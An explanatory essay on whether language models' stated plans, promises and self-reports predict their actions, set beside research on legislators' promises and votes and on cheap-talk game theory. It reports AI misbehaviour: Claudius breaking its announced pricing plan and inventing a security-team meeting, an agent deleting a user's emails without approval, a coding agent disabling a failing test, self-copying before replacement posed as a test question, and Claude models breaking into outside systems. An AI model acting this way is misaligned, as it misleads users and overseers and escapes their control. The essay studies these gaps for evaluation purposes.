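# Whether a language model's stated intentions predict what it later does

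## What is a stated intention, and what does it mean for one to predict an action?

A language model's stated intention is any statement from which a listener could infer what the model will do. It may be a self-description, a forecast, a plan, a promise or a refusal. Models make such statements all the time. Companies now connect models to email, files and payment systems, so researchers can compare the statements with what the same models later do. Political scientists have long compared legislators' speeches with their votes, since both are on public record, but the comparison is newer for language models.

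One simple case comes from a small automated shop in a San Francisco office. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run the shop for about a month in spring 2025. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, customers talked it into handing out many discount codes. One employee then questioned giving Anthropic staff a 25% discount when, by the employee's estimate, they made up 99% of the customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after further discussion, announced a plan to simplify pricing and eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

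Anyone who believed the announcement would have predicted wrongly, though it is hard to say why the model didn't follow through. It may only have been agreeing with whoever had written last. Anthropic speculated that training as a helpful assistant had made the model far too willing to grant requests, which could also have led it to give a code to the next customer who asked. Or the model may have lost track of the announcement. The shop's full history was too long for it to process at once, so it had a tool for keeping notes, and it would have lost any plan it didn't write down. One broken plan, from a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times, is not enough evidence to estimate how often models break their plans.

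### Models, agents and sessions

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines it as simply a conditional distribution, *p*(next token | all the tokens so far), where the tokens so far are called the context. To write a reply, the program draws a token from the distribution, adds it to the context and repeats.

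What a model has already written helps shape what it writes next. Andreas imagines a model that has produced the words "The best evidence that rutabagas are" and then happens to sample "sentient". A plausible continuation must now sound like someone who believes rutabagas are sentient, although nothing earlier in the text called for such an author and the model began with no commitment to any set of beliefs. Andreas makes the same point with an imaginary encyclopedia in which each article has a single author and the authors disagree about the facts. A model trained on it can write articles that contradict each other even though each is consistent on its own. Developers now train their models further to give them the steady character of an assistant, so two conversations with one model should have more in common than two articles by different authors, but how much more has to be measured.

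A session is one conversation whose earlier text the model can still see; a separate session starts without that text. An announcement made on Monday can affect what the model does on Tuesday if the words are still in the context or in notes that the model reads again. Otherwise, any link has to come from a lasting tendency in the model both to say the thing and to do it. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) treats a test in which the stated intention stays in view as an upper bound on how closely actions could match words. Even within a session, the oldest text may be lost during a long task, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at a time (its context window).

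An agent is a language model set up to act over several steps. *EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as a loop. The model receives a task and proposes a tool call, a structured instruction for software to do something, such as edit a file or send a message. Surrounding software, which the paper calls the harness and others call a scaffold, carries out the call and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next step. Without the harness, a model can only produce text about an action. Claudius had tools for searching the web, writing to suppliers, keeping notes and changing prices at the checkout.

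Many models also write out reasoning before they answer or act. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, placed a model in a small text maze with walls, a key and a locked door. At each step the model wrote a passage of reasoning and then chose to move left, right, up or down. Such reasoning enters the context like any other text, though the people or agents the model is talking to may never see it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) counts logged reasoning steps as part of an agent's behaviour, along with the actions it executes. Testing whether reasoning predicts action requires separating the two, with the reasoning treated as the statement and the tool call that follows as the act.

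### Six kinds of statement

The statements that researchers compare with actions differ in how much they commit the speaker to, and when.

| Kind of statement | Example |
|---|---|
| General self-description | "I am careful with other people's money." |
| Forecast about a hypothetical case | "If a newer version were about to replace me, I would not copy myself." |
| Announced plan | "I will query the customer database and then write the summary." |
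| Promise to another party | "I will hold the last two boxes for you until Friday." |
| Refusal | "I will not order that chemical." |
| Explanation of a choice | "I cut the price because the stock was about to expire." |

A general self-description doesn't specify a situation, so almost any single action is compatible with it. A forecast is about a particular situation, which may never arise. Researchers call both kinds of statement "self-reports" when a model makes them in answer to a question about its own traits, values or likely behaviour.

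Plans are easier to check because the act should follow soon. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) sets out a scheme for comparing the tool calls an agent announces with the ones it executes. The agent may do as it announced, call a different tool, call the right tool with different details (another customer's number, say), or never make the call. It may also make a call it never announced. The scheme needs further rules for harmless deviations. For example, an agent that announces a search, reasons for another paragraph and then searches has not broken its plan.

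The wording of a promise matters because the recipient may act on it. When a customer offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, the model replied only that it would keep the request "in mind for future inventory decisions". Almost nothing it did later could have broken that promise. On another occasion, it told customers that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, which it had no means of doing. A model can therefore fail to do what it said because it is unable to.

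A refusal predicts that the model will not do something. Claudius turned down orders for sensitive items, and a listener would expect it to keep doing so. An explanation is about a past action, and it supports a prediction only if the reason given was the real one and will apply again. After the episode with the blazer, Claudius told staff that someone had modified it, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was a person. Its notes described learning this at a meeting with Anthropic's security team, but no such meeting took place.

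### What the word "intention" assumes

In everyday speech, an intention is a state of mind. Andreas borrows the philosopher Michael Bratman's belief-desire-intention model, a standard account in which an agent forms intentions based on its beliefs about how the world is and its desires about how it should be. These intentions lead to actions, including utterances. If people work roughly like this, what they say they will do helps predict what they do, because both come from their intentions. Whether a language model contains anything that plays the same role is disputed. The term "stated intention" refers only to the model's words, so it can be used without settling that dispute. Likewise, saying that a model "promised" or "refused" describes only its text.

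*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines intention differently, again without assuming a mind, by whether a model changes its response once the outcome is guaranteed. Suppose a user reports a heart attack and the model tells them to call an ambulance. If the model drops that advice and suggests aspirin instead when the user's message adds that an ambulance is already on its way, then on this definition it had intended the call. A model can intend something in this sense without announcing it, or announce something it does not intend. Okcu and colleagues likewise use "beliefs" for information that they can read off a model's internal activity or its answers to direct questions, and "commitment" for the point in the written reasoning after which the preferred move no longer changes.

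### Sincerity, accuracy, prediction and causation

Discussions of whether a model "means what it says" tend to run four questions together.

A person's stated intention is sincere if they mean it when they say it. For a model, a workable substitute is whether the statement agrees with other signs of what the model is set to do at that moment, such as reasoning that the listener cannot see. If an agent's private reasoning includes a plan to lower its price but the agent tells the buyer that the price is fixed, its statement is insincere in this limited sense.

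A statement is accurate if things are, or turn out to be, as stated. The plan to end discount codes was inaccurate, even if it was sincere. A model's statement can be accurate about its surroundings without matching what the model does. In some of the failures that Okcu and colleagues examined, the model walked into a wall, yet when they asked it separately about the same position, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. *Agentic Large Language Models* uses the term "knowing-doing gap" for such differences between what a model can predict in words and how it acts.

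Prediction is a comparison. A statement predicts an action if someone who has heard it can forecast the action better than someone who has not:

*P*(action | statement, everything else known) ≠ *P*(action | everything else known).

If 98 in 100 agents would decline to wipe a customer database whatever they had said beforehand, the statement "I would not wipe the database" will nearly always be accurate, but hearing it won't help anyone predict what an agent will do. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) faults earlier research for not checking whether models' stated intentions predict their actions better than a forecast made without consulting the model, such as one based on how other models behave.

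A statement causes an action if the action would have been different had the statement been different or absent. A statement can predict an action without causing it. If a developer instructs an agent never to give discounts, the instruction produces both the sentence "I don't give discounts" and the absence of discounts, and deleting the sentence would not change how the agent acts. But a language model's statements can also cause its actions unusually directly, because they become part of the context from which it generates the next step. Researchers can test for this by changing the text. Okcu and colleagues inserted reasoning written for one decision into another and recorded which move the model then gave.

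A statement can easily have some of these properties without the others. For example, a selling agent might declare "this is my final offer" in ten of twenty negotiations, then lower its price in nine of those ten. It lowers its price in only two of the other ten. Its private reasoning describes the declaration as a bluff. The declaration is insincere and usually false, but a buyer who knows the seller's record can use it to forecast a price cut and be right nine times in ten. An office agent, by contrast, might write "I will send the report on Friday" in some weeks and announce nothing in others. Nothing in its reasoning or instructions conflicts with the statement, so it is as sincere as a model's statement can be. The report goes out on seven Fridays in ten whether or not the agent has announced it, because that depends only on whether the mail server is working. The statement is sincere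 and usually accurate, but it doesn't help predict whether the report will go out.

The same separation exists in human politics. Political scientists use the term "position-taking" for when a legislator takes a public position to win approval. The legislator may still vote in line with that position.

### Who relies on stated intentions

Safety testers rely on stated intentions because observing what a model does is expensive or dangerous. Asking a model what it would do with access to a company's files is far easier than giving it the access. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) gives an example of such a question. The tester tells the model that a version with more safety training will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks, "Will you create a copy of yourself or not?" The paper contrasts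 this with what an agent in that position might actually receive, such as lunch arrangements, a fire-safety policy, a file listing and a cheerful email about a new model. The relevant fact is somewhere in this material, and nobody asks the agent about it. A tester who treats the answer "no" as evidence of safety assumes that it still holds when the input is of this second kind and the model can act rather than only reply.

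Developers have a different need, since they can often see an action but cannot tell what it was for. Bobadilla and colleagues describe a coding agent that has to make a failing test pass and disables one line of the test file. The command is identical whether the agent was experimenting to find the fault or removing a check it could not satisfy. They propose making the agent state a type and a reason for each command before it runs, and treating the statement as a claim to check against the recorded effects. Reconstructing events afterwards can be an enormous job. When Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests, Anthropic widened its search for similar cases to roughly 481 million transcripts, and a first automatic pass marked 9.2 million of them for closer reading (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

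Users rely on stated intentions whenever they approve a plan and then stop watching. They need the approved plan to govern what the agent does next, not only to forecast it accurately. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails it would archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but on her much larger real inbox the agent began deleting emails without approval. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that her instruction appears to have dropped out of the model's working memory as it processed the mail. When Yue asked whether it remembered the rule, the agent replied that it did and that it had violated it. Her question had just put the rule back into the conversation, so the reply is weak evidence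 that the agent still had the rule in its working memory when it began deleting and deliberately disobeyed it.

Other agents are the remaining audience for stated intentions, and they may have the least evidence for judging them. Agents increasingly buy from one another, bargain and divide up work, and each usually sees only the other's messages. When a selling agent writes "this is my final offer", the buying agent has to decide whether to wait for a better one without seeing the seller's reasoning, and often without any record of what the seller did the last time it said this.

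## When do legislators' public statements predict their votes?

Voters can often look up what a candidate did last time, while a buying agent in a negotiation usually cannot check the other side's record. Legislatures publish roll-call votes, which record each member's choice by name, yet political scientists were slow to compare these votes with campaign promises. According to a mid-2000s project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, scholars had studied whether candidates offer voters different positions and whether voters notice, but knew very little about whether the winners then vote as they said they would.

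### Why members take positions

David Mayhew's *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974) assumes that members of the US Congress want above all to be re-elected, and concludes that they would spend much of their time on position-taking. Mayhew defines this as publicly stating a judgement on anything likely to interest political actors. Members can do this in a floor speech or an interview, by adding their names to a bill, or by voting. They are rewarded for the position itself, because a voter can hardly tell whether one representative out of 435 caused a law to pass, but can easily tell whether that representative said the right thing about it.

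A roll-call vote is a public position, just as a speech is. If the same people see both, a member who wants credit for opposing a tax has good reason to vote against it too. But that member may put little effort into stopping the tax.

Highton and Rocca's *Beyond the Roll-Call Arena* (2005), a study of the positions members took on abortion in the 101st Congress (1989–90), showed that speeches and interviews differ from votes in some ways. Members can hardly avoid voting, but elsewhere they can keep quiet. Whether they spoke up depended on how divided and how extreme opinion in their district was, and on whether it agreed with their own view. Party leaders also have less reason to police a speech, since a speech doesn't change the law. Relative to the influence of the district, differences between the parties were smaller outside roll calls than in them. A forecast of votes based on speeches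 therefore includes only members who found it worthwhile to speak, and it relies on statements made when their party was paying less attention.

For decades researchers mostly assumed that voters reward political grandstanding. Park (2023), in *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding*, tested this assumption on hearings of US House committees from 1997 to 2016. Each member gets a few minutes, which they can use to get information from a witness or to make a political point. In Park's opening example, from a 2021 hearing on the response to Hurricane Ida, Representative Ralph Norman used his time with the head of the federal emergency agency to list crises at the border, in Afghanistan and in consumer prices.

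Park counted a statement as grandstanding if it praised or denounced a person or institution, took a policy position on subjective grounds, or used a question to embarrass a witness. Park hired 169 online workers who had passed a test. They compared 3,000 paragraphs in 30,000 pairs, picking the one in each pair that sounded more like grandstanding. A statistical model turned their choices into scores, and machine-learning models trained on those scores rated about a million statements from 12,821 hearings on a scale from 0 to 100. On 300 paragraphs held out of training, the models' scores correlated with the human ones at 0.70. That is good enough for averages over a two-year term, but the score for any single statement has a lot of error.

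Park then compared each member's terms with the same member's other terms, so that lasting differences between people could not produce the result. When a member's average score rose by one point, their share of the vote at the next election rose by 0.07 percentage points. Most members' scores changed by at most 4.3 points from one term to the next, which corresponds to at most about 0.3 percentage points of the vote. A member's success in moving bills through Congress had no detectable effect on vote share. Unlike voters, political action committees, which collect money from organised groups and give it to candidates, gave more to members who were effective lawmakers and did not respond to grandstanding.

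Park notes that these are correlations. A member who is preparing for a hard race may grandstand more and also campaign harder in ways that the data don't capture. A member's grandstanding score was unrelated to their vote share at the *previous* election, which counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that members grandstand more when they already feel safe. The association was strongest in well-attended hearings, which the press is more likely to cover, and turned negative in the least attended ones. Park's study supports Mayhew's claim that talk helps members electorally whether or not anything comes of it. Park did not measure whether the same members then voted as they had talked.

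### Campaign promises and later votes

Wynes (2022) asks whether people who care about climate change should rely on what a candidate says or on some other guide. Party label is the obvious alternative, so any test of campaign statements has to show that they give voters information the label does not.

Before the 1996 election, candidates for Congress could state their policy positions in a questionnaire called the National Political Awareness Test. Ringquist and Dasse (2004), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Campaign Promises?*, matched the winners' answers with their roll-call votes on environmental issues in the 105th Congress (1997–98). Members voted consistently with their answers 73 percent of the time.

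Someone who knew only the member's party would also have forecast many of these votes correctly. But Ringquist and Dasse found that the questionnaire answers helped to predict votes even after they had taken account of party, race, gender, campaign contributions and the member's previous voting record on the environment. This is a demanding comparison. Past votes on the same subject are about the best guide an outsider could ask for, and the answers still added something to them. (Candidates choose whether to fill in the questionnaire, and the statistical models included a correction for that choice.)

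Ringquist, Neshkova and Aamidor (2013), in *Campaign Promises, Democratic Governance, and Environmental Policy in the U.S. Congress*, found that whether members broke a campaign promise depended on their party, the influence of their constituency, the influence of the majority party, and how breaking the promise was likely to affect policy. Members were much more likely to abandon a promise to protect the environment than a promise to oppose environmental protections. Voters should therefore discount "I will support stricter limits on pollution" more than "I will oppose them", even if both come from candidates with the same overall record.

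One explanation is that environmental protection is popular with voters, so candidates endorse it freely before the election and meet resistance from their party or local industry afterwards. That would fit Mayhew's account, but it would also fit candidates who were sincere and later gave way. On promises in general, the 2004 paper concludes that candidates routinely act to keep them, while the 2013 paper concludes that legislators routinely defect from them. Either description is fair, since votes matched promises 73 percent of the time.

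Environmental votes may not be typical. The Indiana Daily Student's *Professor studies political promises* (2004) reported on a wider project by Ringquist and his students, which covered 1992 to 2002 and six policy areas, including health care, welfare, crime and foreign affairs. Voting records supported about 62 percent of the campaign claims in that project. Neither party was more reliable overall, but Republicans followed through less often on the environment and Democrats less often on gun control. How a politician's party has behaved on an issue is therefore a better guide than the politician's general reputation for honesty.

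Other researchers have reported better results with a looser standard. Tracy Sulkin, a political scientist at the University of Illinois, studied about 400 representatives and 85 senators who won election in 1998, 2000 or 2002. The university's *Promises, Promises* (2008) reports Sulkin's conclusion that campaigns do a fairly good job of letting voters predict what the winners will do. Sulkin later told Craig Chamberlain of the university's news bureau that a "promise" in this research meant any issue a candidate discussed in campaign advertisements. The test was whether the member then worked on that issue in Congress. Someone who advertises about education and later introduces education bills has kept the promise in this sense, whatever the bills would do to schools. This shows that candidates do take up the subjects they talk about, but it is a weaker result than a match between a stated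 position and a vote.

A promise to work with the other party is even vaguer. *Consequential Campaigning* (Dobson, Volden and Wiseman, 2024) examines House members who had campaigned on bipartisanship. They varied in how energetically they later cosponsored bills with the other party, but as a group they differed from their colleagues in what they achieved as lawmakers, by a statistically significant margin. The promise therefore gave some information about the member, though it was an unreliable guide to whether that member would work with the other party.

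All these studies concern things a member can do alone, but keeping a promise to pass a law depends on other people. Royed, Thomson and colleagues (2017) checked more than 20,000 pledges that parties made in 57 election campaigns in 12 countries, and found that parties that entered government were significantly more likely to fulfil their pledges than other parties. Some of that difference must reflect power rather than sincerity, because an opposition party can still want a policy but be unable to enact it. Roll calls largely avoid this problem, since every member present can vote as promised.

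### Members who vote against bills they cosponsored

A cosponsor is a legislator who formally adds their name to a colleague's bill. Cosponsorship is about as specific as a political statement can be, because the legislator publicly supports a single text that legislators will vote on if it reaches the floor. Bernhard and Sulkin (2013) argue in *Commitment and Consequences* that this makes cosponsorship work as a commitment. A bill's author gathers cosponsors to show that the bill has support and makes plans that rely on them, so a cosponsor who then votes no harms a colleague they will have to deal with again.

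If that is right, members should rarely go back on a cosponsorship, should have a strategic reason when they do, and should be penalized for it. Bernhard and Sulkin examined every cosponsorship decision in the House from the 101st to the 108th Congress (1989 to 2004) and found patterns consistent with this. The penalty they had in mind is that other members become less willing to support the bills of someone who has let a colleague down. It is hard to be certain that the broken pledge causes the loss of support, because a member who is drifting away from their party, for example, might both break more pledges and attract fewer cosponsors.

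Reversals are rare in general, but they can be common on one bill. In May 2014 the House voted 303 to 121 to pass the USA Freedom Act, which was meant to limit the government's bulk collection of telephone records. Of the bill's 152 cosponsors, 76 voted against it. Kirkland and Harden (2016) begin *Representation, Competing Principals, and Waffling on Bills in US Legislatures* with this case, and use "waffling" to mean sponsoring or cosponsoring a bill and then voting against it on final passage.

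Their explanation is that legislators answer to both the voters at home and their party's leaders in the chamber. When both want the same thing, a member who supported a bill has no reason to oppose it later. When they disagree, the member may cosponsor the bill to please one side and vote against it to please the other. Several of their examples follow this pattern. In 2010, six Republican senators voted against creating a commission on the national debt that they had cosponsored, after their leader, Mitch McConnell, came out against it. In 2012, the Democratic representative Dutch Ruppersberger voted against his own cybersecurity bill after his party's leaders and the White House objected.

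Kirkland and Harden tested the idea with cosponsorships and final votes from the lower chambers of 46 state legislatures. Members most often cosponsored a bill and then voted against it when they had moderate districts and extreme leaders, or extreme districts and moderate leaders. Because the effect appeared in both directions, it is less likely that moderates or extremists are simply less reliable. The effect was stronger in majority parties than in minority parties, and strongest where the majority had a lot of control over which bills came to a vote.

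The pattern held less neatly in Congress. In the US House of 2011–12, Democrats, then the minority, waffled more when their districts were more ideologically extreme. Among the majority Republicans, waffling was unrelated to how extreme the district was. Kirkland and Harden had used their state results to predict what they would find in the House, and they consider the prediction successful. But the simple rule that conflicting pressure produces reversals would not, on its own, have predicted the Republican result.

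Legislators sometimes vote against a bill they cosponsored without having changed their minds. By the time the USA Freedom Act reached the floor, House leaders and the Obama administration had agreed on weaker limits than the original bill contained. A cosponsor who wanted the stronger version could consistently vote no. In their later book, *Indecision in American Legislatures*, Harden and Kirkland point out that legislators may also appear to switch sides for tactical reasons. In the US Senate, only someone on the winning side can ask for a second vote, so a leader whose measure is about to fail will sometimes vote against it to be able to bring it back. A count of cosponsors who voted against their bills will include cases like these unless someone reads the history of each bill.

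A pledge also predicts a legislator's vote less reliably when nobody expects a vote to be held. *Selective Reciprocity in Bipartisan Collaboration* (Dobson, 2026) analysed 401,720 bills from 43 state legislatures between 2009 and 2018. In chambers where one party held at least two-thirds of the seats, members of the majority supported the minority's bills mainly when those bills were unlikely to pass. Cynthia Thielen, a Republican who served for 30 years in Hawaii's heavily Democratic legislature, cosponsored the majority's bills nearly 80 percent of the time, and Democrats cosponsored hers at about half that rate. In more evenly balanced chambers, where each party needed the other's votes, bipartisan support was more likely to help a bill advance.

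Bernhard and Sulkin found that legislators rarely renege on their cosponsorships, but most cosponsorships are never tested because most bills die in committee. A member can therefore get credit for cosponsoring many bills without ever having to choose between the pledge and the party.

### Votes that cannot change the law

A vote on a bill with no chance of becoming law is close to being just a public statement. If members use such votes for publicity and think harder when a bill could become law, their symbolic votes should be a poor guide to their serious ones. Gray and Jenkins (2022), in *Messaging, policy and "credible" votes*, set out to measure how members' votes differ between the two cases.

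Their opening example is the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. The House passed it by 219 to 212 in March 2010, when everyone knew the vote would decide whether it became law. In January 2011, a new Republican majority voted 245 to 189 to repeal it, although the Senate and the president were certain to block the repeal. The House later held dozens of similar votes. In 2017, when Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency and could have repealed the law, the House would not pass the sweeping repeal it had passed in 2016.

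To see whether this was typical, Gray and Jenkins sorted the roll calls of the four Congresses under Obama into two groups. Of the 1,737 votes on final passage that needed only a simple majority, they classed 582 as "credible", meaning that the bill had a real chance of becoming law. They judged this using only what members could have known beforehand. Funding bills and other legislation that Congress has to pass always counted as credible. When different parties controlled the two chambers, a bill that had already passed one chamber counted if at least 20 minority-party members in the House, or ten in the Senate, had voted for it there. All other roll calls, including those on amendments and procedure, went into the second group.

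They then estimated each member's "ideal point" twice, once from each group of votes. An ideal point is a position on a left-right line, chosen so that all members' positions together best account for who voted with whom. The two sets of positions correlated at 0.97 in the House and 0.96 in the Senate. Only Senate Republicans looked noticeably different, forming a tight bloc on symbolic and procedural votes but spreading out when a law was at stake, so much that the moderate Republican Susan Collins was indistinguishable from the moderate Democrat Ben Nelson. Gray and Jenkins suggest that McConnell's strategy of constant obstruction held the party together on votes where members gave up little by staying united.

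Party accounts for most of the 0.97 correlation. In the House, the average Democrat and the average Republican were 1.86 units apart on this scale, while members typically lay within 0.3 to 0.4 units of their own party's average. With numbers like these, the correlation would be about 0.87 even if members' positions within their party on credible votes were unrelated to their positions on the rest. The observed 0.97 corresponds to a correlation within parties of very roughly 0.8. That is still high, so symbolic votes reveal a good deal about who the moderates are, though less than the 0.97 suggests.

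Gray and Jenkins repeated the analysis for the Eisenhower years, 1953 to 1960, when both parties were much more mixed. The scores were again broadly similar, but the differences were larger. In the House, Republicans and Southern Democrats voted more alike on credible bills than on the full set of votes, and members who looked moderate on all votes looked even more moderate on credible bills.

Ideal points describe where members stand relative to one another, so this method also can't detect a change that leaves their order the same. If every Republican had become more cautious about repealing the health law once repeal was possible, the correlation would not have changed. The method therefore can't rule out a change like the one in 2017. This may also explain why Ringquist and colleagues found that the likely consequences for policy affected whether members broke their promises, while Gray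 and Jenkins found so little effect of the stakes. Ringquist and colleagues measured whether members did what they had said on a particular issue, while Gray and Jenkins measured whether members kept the same position relative to other members.

Gray and Jenkins call members "honest messengers" and offer two possible explanations for the similarity. Members may vote their real policy preferences even when nothing depends on the vote, or, as Mayhew would argue, they may care mostly about the positions people see them take and treat serious votes as messages too. Which explanation is true makes no difference to forecasting a vote. The same constituents, donors and party leaders can see the same kind of record in both groups of votes, so the comparison shows the effect of changing the stakes for the same audience.

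### Speaking to the district, voting with the party

*Estimating Intra-Party Preferences* (Schwarz, Traber and Benoit, 2015) examined a long debate in the Swiss parliament in 2002–03 about a new nuclear energy law and two popular initiatives against nuclear power. The debate was suitable for comparing speeches with votes because it included 66 roll-call votes and almost anyone could speak. Party leaders have little formal power over who speaks, and a member who disagrees with the party can file a petition and receive five minutes to defend it.

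The researchers estimated positions from the votes much as Gray and Jenkins did. For the speeches, they used an equivalent method based on word counts, which finds the single dimension that best explains why some speakers use certain words more than others and places each speaker on it. No one has to label words as pro-nuclear beforehand. After dropping speeches in French and speakers with fewer than 500 words, they had 30 members to compare.

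Across those 30, positions estimated from speeches and from votes correlated at 0.94. Party again explains much of this correlation, but even within a party, members who voted further to the right tended to speak further to the right. Social Democrats and Greens voted almost identically, though their speeches put them at a range of positions. Speeches and votes matched better in the centre and right-wing parties, whose members voted more freely.

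Members' speeches were more anti-nuclear the more their cantons supported the two anti-nuclear initiatives in the May 2003 Swiss referendum, even among members of the same party with similar voting records. Support for phasing out nuclear power ranged from 23 percent in Aargau, which had three of the country's five reactors, to 52 percent in the city of Basel. The researchers found no such effect when they used the same referendum results to predict members' votes. They conclude that members voted with their parties but used their speeches to appeal to their constituencies.

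Even so, the speeches of the two camps remained clearly distinct on the main question, and nobody on the left defended nuclear power and then voted against it. Some of the variation may reflect word choice rather than opinion. A Social Democrat who attacks nuclear energy on technical and economic grounds uses many of the same words as its defenders, so a method based on word counts will place that speaker closer to them than a listener who understood the speech would. The study also covers a single, unusually prominent debate in a country with loose party control over speeches. Schwarz and colleagues expect similar results where parties let members speak freely but expect them to vote with the party, and say that the pattern could differ on less controversial matters.

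### Which conditions matter, and how good the evidence is

Conflicting pressure from voters and party leaders is the best-supported explanation for why legislators vote against their statements. The pattern appears in both the 46 state chambers and the Swiss debate, even though the statements and the ways of measuring them differed. Whether members of Congress broke their environmental promises also depended on both party and constituency. The main weakness of this evidence is that legislators cannot be randomly assigned to districts. Members whose voters and leaders disagree probably also face closer elections and more attention from lobbyists, and these influences are hard to separate.

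The evidence that specific statements predict legislators' behavior better than vague ones is weaker than it looks, because it comes from comparing separate studies. Members seldom vote against a bill they cosponsored. They depart from their questionnaire answers in about a quarter of environmental votes, and those who campaign on bipartisanship show no consistent increase in bipartisan cosponsorship. This pattern fits the idea that precision matters, but cosponsoring a bill also differs from answering a questionnaire in other ways. Members do it in office, in front of colleagues, after the bill is written, and often shortly before the vote. None of these studies varied how specific a statement was while keeping the rest the same.

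Bernhard and Sulkin's results suggest that colleagues can enforce a pledge by punishing legislators who break it, but the evidence that voters do so is mixed. Sulkin told Chamberlain that members who kept their promises did better at the next election, and that those without a serious opponent kept fewer of them, as one would expect if voters were watching. But Matsusaka (2025), in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, found that legislators from competitive districts were no more likely than others to vote as their constituents wanted, and neither were those who could run again. When legislators' own ideology conflicted with their constituents' preferences, they followed their ideology 72 percent of the time.

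Matsusaka compared votes with what citizens wanted, not with what legislators had promised, so both results can be right. But they suggest different reasons for a match between words and votes. If members keep their promises because they fear voters, those about to retire should become less predictable. If members mostly say what they believe and then vote on the same beliefs, retirement should change little, and their promises would help predict their votes without constraining them.

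All of these studies needed a public record to match statements with actions, so the importance of a recorded act is mostly an inference. They leave out unrecorded actions, such as quietly killing a bill in committee or asking a leader not to schedule a vote. Mayhew's argument gives a reason to expect less consistency in those actions, because a member who gets credit for the position alone loses nothing by abandoning it where voters cannot see.

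## When can a statement that costs nothing be informative?

A position that a politician can drop without losing anything is close to what economists call cheap talk, which is communication that doesn't directly change anyone's payoff, binds nobody and can't be checked by the listener at the time. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that a sensible listener can still learn from it. Listeners act on what they hear, so the speaker has a reason to tell the truth if a misinformed listener would make a choice that hurts them both.

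In their example, Sally applies to a firm with one demanding job and one undemanding job, and only she knows whether her ability is high or low. If she would be bored in the easy job with high ability and miserable in the hard one with low ability, the firm can believe what she says about her ability. But if the demanding job pays so much better that she wants it whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, and the firm learns nothing from it. In general, cheap talk can inform only if speakers who know different things also want different things from the listener (Sobel, 2007, *Signaling Games*).

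### Crawford and Sobel's game

Most speakers fall somewhere between those two Sallys. They want the listener's belief to be roughly right but skewed in their own favor. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much such a speaker can convey.

Take an official who knows how much money a public project needs and a minister who decides how much to spend. The need, *t*, is a number from 0 to 1, and the minister considers every value equally likely. The minister wants to spend exactly *a* = *t*. The official likes big projects and wants *a* = *t* + *b*, where *b* is a bias that both of them know about. Each loses the square of the distance between actual spending and their own ideal:

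minister's payoff = −(*a* − *t*)²

official's payoff = −(*a* − *t* − *b*)²

Exact reports cannot work here. Let *b* be 0.05. If the minister believes the reports, an official who knows that the project needs 0.40 will report 0.45. A minister who expects this will subtract 0.05, an official who expects the subtraction will add another 0.05, and so on. Farrell and Rabin point out that this argument rules out only precise messages. If the minister will choose only among a few widely spaced amounts, the smallest possible exaggeration may be bigger than the official wants.

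With a bias of 1/20, the following arrangement is stable, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its own behaviour alone.

| Official's message | What it means | What the minister spends |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | need is between 0 and 2/15 (0.13) | 1/15 (0.07) |
| "Middle" | need is between 2/15 and 7/15 (0.47) | 3/10 (0.30) |
| "High" | need is between 7/15 and 1 | 11/15 (0.73) |

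The minister spends the midpoint of the interval the official names, since that is the best guess of the need. An official who knows the need is 0.40 wants spending of 0.45. Saying "middle" leads to spending of 0.30, which is closer to 0.45 than the 0.73 that "high" would produce, so the official truthfully says "middle".

The cut-offs come from the officials who sit exactly on them. An official at a cut-off must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, so the official's ideal spending must lie halfway between the two amounts they produce. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of a game theory course at MIT, shows that this one condition at each cut-off is enough, because everyone below it then prefers the lower message and everyone above it the higher one. For three neighbouring cut-offs *t*₀, *t*₁ and *t*₂ the condition is

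*t*₁ + *b* = ½ × [(*t*₀ + *t*₁)/2 + (*t*₁ + *t*₂)/2],

which simplifies to (*t*₂ − *t*₁) = (*t*₁ − *t*₀) + 4*b*. Each interval is therefore longer than the one below it by 4*b*. If there are *N* intervals and the first has length *L*, their lengths add up to *NL* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1), which must equal 1. The first interval needs a positive length, so *N* messages are possible only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1.

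At *b* = 1/20, this means *N*(*N* − 1) must be less than 10. Three messages give 6 and four give 12, so three is the maximum. The three intervals then have lengths 2/15, 5/15 and 8/15, in that order. At *b* = 1/4, *N*(*N* − 1) would have to be less than 2, which rules out even two messages, so the official can convey nothing when the bias is 1/4 or more.

Three vague messages reduce the minister's average squared error from 1/12, or about 0.083, with no information to about 0.016, even though the official would always like to push spending up. The official's low message is the most precise because it goes against the known bias.

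Three is only the most that this official can convey. There is always another stable outcome, which economists call babbling, in which the minister ignores everything and the official therefore has no reason to say anything meaningful. Farrell and Rabin consider babbling absurd between people who share a language and have little reason to deceive each other, since people start from the ordinary meaning of words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the original proof and corrected them, but the theorem stands.)

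People are also more honest than this theory predicts. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) reviews laboratory and field research in which human senders disclosed more than predicted and receivers trusted biased senders more than they should have.

### Talking about what one will do

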